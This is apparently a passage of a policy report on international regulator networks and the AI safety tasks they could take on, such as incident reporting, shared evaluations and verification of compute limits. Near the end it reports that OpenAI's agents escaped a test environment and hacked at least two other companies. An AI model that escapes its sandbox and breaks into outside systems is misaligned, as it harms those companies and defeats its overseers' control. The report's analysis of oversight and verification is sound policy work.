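The 1996 test ban treaty put the seismologists' work to permanent use, and national laws made the Basel capital standard binding. But formal negotiations can begin too early, as they did in 1958. A formal rule is more likely to help after specialists have had time to find their mistakes.

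A channel can work without becoming legally binding. IOSCO's memorandum has stayed non-binding for more than twenty years, and its use has grown greatly in that time. National law still matters, but regulators get the laws they need before they sign.

Of the 149 bodies that Vabulas and Snidal identified, only 36 had become more formal. Twenty-one of these had added a permanent secretariat, four had adopted a treaty, and 11 had done both, which took them more than 20 years on average. Another 94 were still fully informal in 2017, at an average age of 19 years.

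### Evidence that a channel changed something

The effects of an arrangement are a better measure of its success than its survival, since a committee can meet for decades without achieving anything. Silvers's two studies of the IOSCO memorandum measured its effects. Regulators joined in different years, and the memorandum connects two countries only once both have joined. Singapore joined in 2005, when Germany was already a member, but Switzerland didn't join until 2010. If the memorandum encourages investment, Singaporean investment should have grown faster in Germany than in Switzerland after 2005, and investment in Switzerland should have started catching up in 2010.

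Silvers applied this reasoning to 2001–2017 shareholding data covering 88 investing countries and 203 receiving countries. He found that a connection was associated with an increase of about 11 per cent in cross-border investment, relative to comparable pairs of countries without one. In the other study, the SEC was about three times as likely to take enforcement action against a US-listed foreign company once the memorandum connected the SEC with the company's home regulator.

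Silvers's method controls for anything that makes a country more attractive to all investors in a given year. He concedes that it cannot rule out every change specific to a pair of countries. A more traditional statistical technique gave an estimated increase in investment of 20 per cent. In a rival study, Lang and colleagues found no net change in investment between countries, only a shift within each country towards companies also listed in the United States. Silvers replies that their study could not control for economic changes in the recipient country.

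The enforcement result is better evidence that the channel worked, because regulators created the memorandum to help them investigate. Silvers had an interest, since he listed an affiliation with the SEC, but the result is consistent with the growth in requests.

Few other networks have been tested this way. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) observed that evidence on the performance of European regulatory networks was scarce. They also noted that practices can spread through a network whether or not they work, so a standard's popularity is weak evidence that it is effective.

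### Missing failures and powerful governments

The eight cases are few and hand-picked, and they can cover at most eight of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no conditions. Financial networks would also look less successful if the comparison gave equal space to insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. Verdier (2013) notes that there was almost no progress on these subjects during years when detailed rules on bank capital were in place.

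Channels that fail quietly are hard to include because they leave few records. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their data may favour bodies that left records. They found that 19 of the 149 informal bodies, or 13 per cent, had ended without a replacement, compared with 34 per cent of formal organisations. If they missed 50 informal bodies that also ended this way, the figure would be 69 out of 199, or about 35 per cent, and their apparent advantage would disappear.

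The informal bodies are also younger on average, so they have had less time to fail. The data exclude lower-level networks that deal mainly with technical questions, and therefore most of the channels in the table. The 149 bodies are evidence that an arrangement can last without a treaty, but they are only indirect evidence about technical agencies.

Support from powerful governments may explain some successes better than the channels do. According to Silvers, heads of state pushed for the IOSCO memorandum after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they wanted to stop terrorists from moving money. This makes his results more credible, because investors probably did not bring the memorandum about. But regulators without such support might achieve much less. Kempthorne, in *Governing International Securities Markets*, compared four IOSCO standards from 1991 to 2010 and found that the influence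 of regulators, legislatures and states varied by standard.

In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) uses data on bodies created between 1950 and 2005 to link the growth of informal bodies partly to governments' domestic opponents. He warns that if governments chose informal bodies for that reason, many of them may be badly suited to the problems they face.

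The effects of a channel can also be hard to separate from those of great-power interests. The United States and the European Union largely agreed on financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, which made cooperation easier. Newman and Posner argue in *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation* that non-binding international standards had helped produce this agreement by influencing domestic political contests. Contacts between regulators may therefore have changed what the governments wanted. This did not happen with China, which opened its audit files only under threat of a trading ban.

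## Which AI safety tasks such channels could carry

AI safety institutes already share test methods, and they could write the definitions and forms that incident reports need. Few of them can offer meaningful mutual recognition, because most cannot require a company to take a test. They have no power to impose joint limits on frontier models, since a government would have to impose such a limit on its own companies and check that its rivals were doing the same.

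| Task | Kind of problem | What an agency would disclose | Do the institutes have the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Coordination | Test designs, software and ways to get the best out of a model | Yes |
| Report incidents | Coordination if the sender also benefits, otherwise restraint | What happened, which model was involved, perhaps the developer's logs | Mostly no |
| Recognise each other's evaluations | Coordination, with a temptation to be lenient | Full results and enough detail to check them | Only if they also regulate |
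| Limit development or release | Restraint | Training plans, use of computing power, unreleased models | No |

### Sharing test methods

Institutes that use the same method can build on each other's results, and none of them gains by quietly switching to a different method. But a good test can also help a developer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Evaluators use this prompt to draw out a model's capabilities, but it improved performance so much that some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

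This is another reason, besides the risk of misuse, for institutes to keep their most sensitive cyber and biological tests among allies.

### Reporting incidents

Whether countries will report incidents without enforcement depends on who benefits. Suppose sending a warning harms the sender by 2 units, because it reveals a weakness, and benefits the country that receives it by 5. If two countries warn each other, each gains 3. If only one sends warnings, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. Each country therefore does better by sending no warnings, whatever the other does.

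Now suppose an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese network. The Americans still lose 2 by sending a warning, but they gain 4 because China is less likely to treat the intrusion as an attack. That leaves them 2 better off, even if China never sends a warning in return. A channel could therefore start with incidents that cross borders and add accidents inside a company's own laboratory later.

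Any such channel needs the definition and threshold that the US-China one still lacks. Bucknall and colleagues add that the agencies would have to specify who should receive which information. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) calls for shared categories of failures, vulnerabilities and misuse, so that countries can compare risks. Institutes could write these categories without new powers, but to send a warning, most would need a company to tell them about the incident and their government to let them pass it on. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep quiet.

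### Recognising each other's evaluations

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual recognition among safety institutes as one way to make national approaches to AI compatible. Under mutual recognition, a company would have to prepare a model for testing only once, and an institute could spend its limited staff time on untested models.

Recognizing another country's test results matters most when testing is compulsory, because the recognizing country then gives up a test it could have required. The British institute cannot require tests, so it has none to waive. The EU AI Office has regulatory powers, but if it accepted a British evaluation, it would be relying on a body that sees only what companies choose to show it.

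Repeating a test is also useful because the second test can catch what the first missed. If two institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and test the model independently, the chance that both miss it is only 4 per cent. Under recognition, one institute accepts the other's result without repeating the test, so the chance goes back to 20 per cent. Less is lost if both use the same method, because they would probably make the same mistakes and a second test would add little.

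An institute might also be lenient with its own country's companies, as some bank supervisors were. Bucknall and colleagues describe early research on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, which would reduce the need for trust. Until such audits work, recognition is realistic only between close allies.

### Copying the financial bodies

*How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026) recommends the Basel Committee as a model for online safety regulators. Owen Bennett, who used to run international online safety at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote it after a scandal over "nudification" with xAI's chatbot Grok, in which regulators in different countries had coordinated little. He argues that countries will never agree on what content should be illegal, but that their regulators could agree on when a company must assess its risks and how they will judge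 the assessment. Satisfying one regulator would then bring a company closer to satisfying the others, and a company that defied one would risk trouble with all of them.

Bennett thinks this needs no treaty or new UN body, because the regulators can use the laws they already have. He also wants them to share what they learn about companies. Strict confidentiality rules make this difficult, though he points out that competition and data protection authorities have overcome similar ones.

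AI safety institutes could likewise agree on how a frontier developer should assess its risks. But most of the institutes, unlike Bennett's regulators, have no rulebook to enforce. A Basel Committee for AI would need members with powers over AI companies, and most countries would have to create those powers first. Its members would probably also loosen a common limit when it hurt their own firms, as the Basel Committee's members do.

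The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a broader model. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and specialised networks of regulators, and it consults about 70 other jurisdictions (FSB, 2026). A similar body for AI could include both the institutes and officials who can give companies orders.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recommends borrowing functions from several institutions instead of copying one. It takes managing new risks to global stability from the FSB, setting common standards from the civil aviation organisation, and building scientific consensus from the UN's climate panel. This is sensible, since no existing body does all three, although Microsoft also has a commercial interest in compatible rules because it sells AI in many countries.

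The existing FSB could not do this work itself. In June it stated that its AI practices for financial institutions were not meant as an international standard and did not address the recent risks from frontier models, though it added that some of the practices would still help. Financial regulators can tell a bank how to use a model, but they have no authority over how a developer builds it.

### The Brookings proposal

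Kerry and his co-authors, who work at the research institutes Brookings and CEPS, oppose a central AI regulator. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI had called for one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and his co-authors would rather expand the existing groups of governments, standards bodies and institutes into a "network of networks". They argue that AI changes too quickly and raises too many different problems for one body, and that a central organisation could get stuck in bureaucracy or in disputes between the great powers. With several groups, some can fail without stopping the rest.

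Their best example is the G7, a group of rich democracies that agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in late 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Another 49 governments then joined a group supporting the code, and a separate organisation, the OECD, developed a way for companies to report how they apply it.

The example shows that a network can write and spread a text quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that companies behave differently as a result. Having several groups also helps more when any one of them can complete the task than when all of them must act. If three channels each have an independent 50 per cent chance of delivering a warning, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will deliver it. But if three countries must all enforce a limit on frontier models, with the same independent chances, there is only a 12.5 per cent chance that all three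 will. Kerry and colleagues themselves warn that companies can exploit differences between national rules.

Others see the number of groups as the problem. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) argues that fragmentation produces incompatible rules, erodes trust and risks leaving the benefits of AI unequally shared. It says the UN's new dialogue on AI should bring the separate efforts into one coherent structure. The Atlantic Council takes a middle position. It thinks there are already enough organisations but that they lack ways to work together, such as common reporting standards. It says "technical cooperation need not wait" for political agreement, which it expects to be slow.

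### What rivals could safely work on together

Rivals have more to fear from cooperation than allies do. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They then assess four areas of work.

| Area | Why it may be safe | What could go wrong |
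|---|---|---|
| Verification | It confirms a claim both sides already know about | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself; a rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | They write down what both sides already know | A country or company steers the text to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | General testing software reveals little | A rival uses shared computing power for harmful purposes or tampers with shared software |
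| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false content reveal little | Methods improve the rival's models; cyber tests expose secrets |

They judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but don't rank the areas within each pair. Verification here means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. An evaluation is meant to discover something new about the model, so it is more likely to give away something useful. The two sides can also agree in advance to limit what a verification method reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors that could record only an agreed level of detail. The two sides could also develop the method in public and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws.

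Protocols include safety frameworks for companies and standards for reporting incidents or protecting model weights. Nobody has to share a model to write one.

The ranking is a useful guide to where to start, but Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks, not the benefits. They don't advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas. Studying verification is also less risky than using it, because using it eventually requires inspectors to enter a real data centre.

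Even so, verification is probably the most valuable subject for American and Chinese specialists to work on, because a joint limit would depend on it. They could begin this research before their governments agreed on any limit, as the Group of Scientific Experts did with seismology. It would not require regulatory powers, so the universities and laboratories in China's AI safety association could take part.

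### Objections to relying on agencies

The case for agency channels is that agencies act quickly, understand the technology, need no legislature's approval, and attract little attention.

An institute can agree on a test with a foreign partner in a few months, but this speed is of limited use if it then has to wait for a private company to provide the model. A treaty alone would not solve this, because institutes would still need national laws that let them demand models from developers.

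Expertise is an advantage, but the tests are still immature, as the Network's list of open questions shows. Kerry and colleagues quote an international expert report that found developers "still understand little" about how their models operate. This is a good reason for institutes to compare methods now, and also a reason not to make a company's permission to release a model depend on a single test score.

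Avoiding ratification saves years, but a minister can stop an arrangement that no legislature has approved. The White House interrupted the British institute's access to new American models without breaking any treaty. Ratification would have made this more awkward but not impossible, since governments also withdraw from treaties.

Low visibility lets specialists from rival countries talk while their leaders quarrel, but it also reduces accountability. When an institute decides which dangers to test for, or whether to warn another country, its decisions affect people who may never hear of them. Companies may hear of them because the institutes depend on their cooperation, so companies have more influence than the public. In the United States, the duty to report non-binding agreements to Congress improves accountability only if the agency considers an agreement significant.

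New America, an American think tank, proposed in 2024 that civil society groups hold their own dialogues alongside the institutes' Network. It took inspiration from the Pugwash conferences on nuclear risks, which began in 1957 with 22 scientists from 10 countries. Such meetings would bring in more opinions, but invited experts are not accountable to the public either. The institutes could do more for accountability by publishing their rules for sharing information and, after a delay, the number and type of warnings they have sent. Publishing the rules would not require them to reveal a model's weaknesses.

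Countries outside these groups have a related complaint. Kenya is the only African country among the Network's ten members. The Atlantic Council points out that companies sell AI systems in many societies that have little influence over the standards, and that tests from a few countries may not show how a system performs elsewhere. Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and concluded that Western governments are preoccupied with the US-China race and are overlooking a different approach to AI governance in most of the world.

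A small group can justify excluding others from a discussion of dangerous cyber tests, but excluding them is harder to justify when the group writes standards that everyone will have to use. The ISO and IEC committee on AI is a fairer place to write those standards because it has members from 59 countries, according to Kerry and colleagues.

### Calls to pace frontier AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). (A prisoner's dilemma is another name for a restraint problem.)

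On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison's blog lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories. The signatories fear that AI systems will soon automate AI research while companies face intense pressure to compete, and that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* notes that the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress, before anyone needs them, and does not ask for an immediate pause. The world currently lacks such tools, according to a passage quoted in Fortune (2026).

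The statement is vague about what the tools would be, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes some candidates. Companies would notify their government before a large training run, and data centres would report how they used their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

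If a company secretly used 2 per cent of a country's registered chips, 100 random challenges would have about an 87 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. The method would not detect unregistered chips, just as an accurate inventory of declared plutonium missed what some Soviet plants had hidden. Belfield therefore wants each advanced chip to have a unique identity number and a record of who has held it. He concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power. Automated AI research might help them do so.

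A limit on release is easier to check than a limit on development, because releases are public. If two governments informally agreed that no company would release a frontier model until an institute had tested it, a breach would be obvious within days. The other government could respond by letting its own companies release untested models, and that threat might be enough to maintain the agreement without inspectors. But a company could still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is what the governments fear most.

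An informal limit on development would probably fail without verification. If a company secretly completed a new model every four months, a government that took a year to find out could be three models behind. Knowing this risk from the start, the government might break the agreement first. Making the limit binding would change little if nobody could detect a breach.

Governments have some power to hold models back. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. In both cases one government restrained its own companies, and no foreign government promised restraint in return. The planned US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*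 (2026)).

### Binding treaties, or no global rules

Belfield wants a more formal arrangement than a network of institutes. He proposes an International AI Agency, similar to the IAEA, to check that countries regulate frontier AI properly. Under a second agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. His main reason is that governments need assurance that nobody is training dangerous models in secret. He also thinks chips provide unusual leverage, because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that governments control.

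This leverage weakens as China builds more of its own chips. Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build and suggests that it could grow out of the institutes' Network, so people who support treaties can also support agency channels as a first step. Some campaigners go further and want a moratorium on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute open letter supporting one.

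The Trump administration rejects global rules mainly to keep the American lead. Trump gave that reason for his reluctance to add new guardrails when he agreed to the incident channel in September, The Straits Times reported. Bessent gave a congressional committee two further arguments, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He warned that large AI companies could capture the regulators and stifle competition, and he accused Chinese developers of copying American models, saying it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this."

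China says it prefers to work through the UN, where governments make the decisions, while Washington has given companies and other private groups a larger role, as Kerry and colleagues explain. Amodei suggested a third course in a June essay, describing cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls, according to The Decoder. Such an alliance could slow its own companies but would leave China free to continue.

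Bessent is right to worry about regulatory capture, since large banks strongly influenced the Basel rules. But this is a better argument for public negotiations and independent testing than for no international rules. His concern about China is harder to answer. Inspections could reassure the US government that China was keeping to a limit, but the US would still have to prefer a joint slowdown to keeping its lead.
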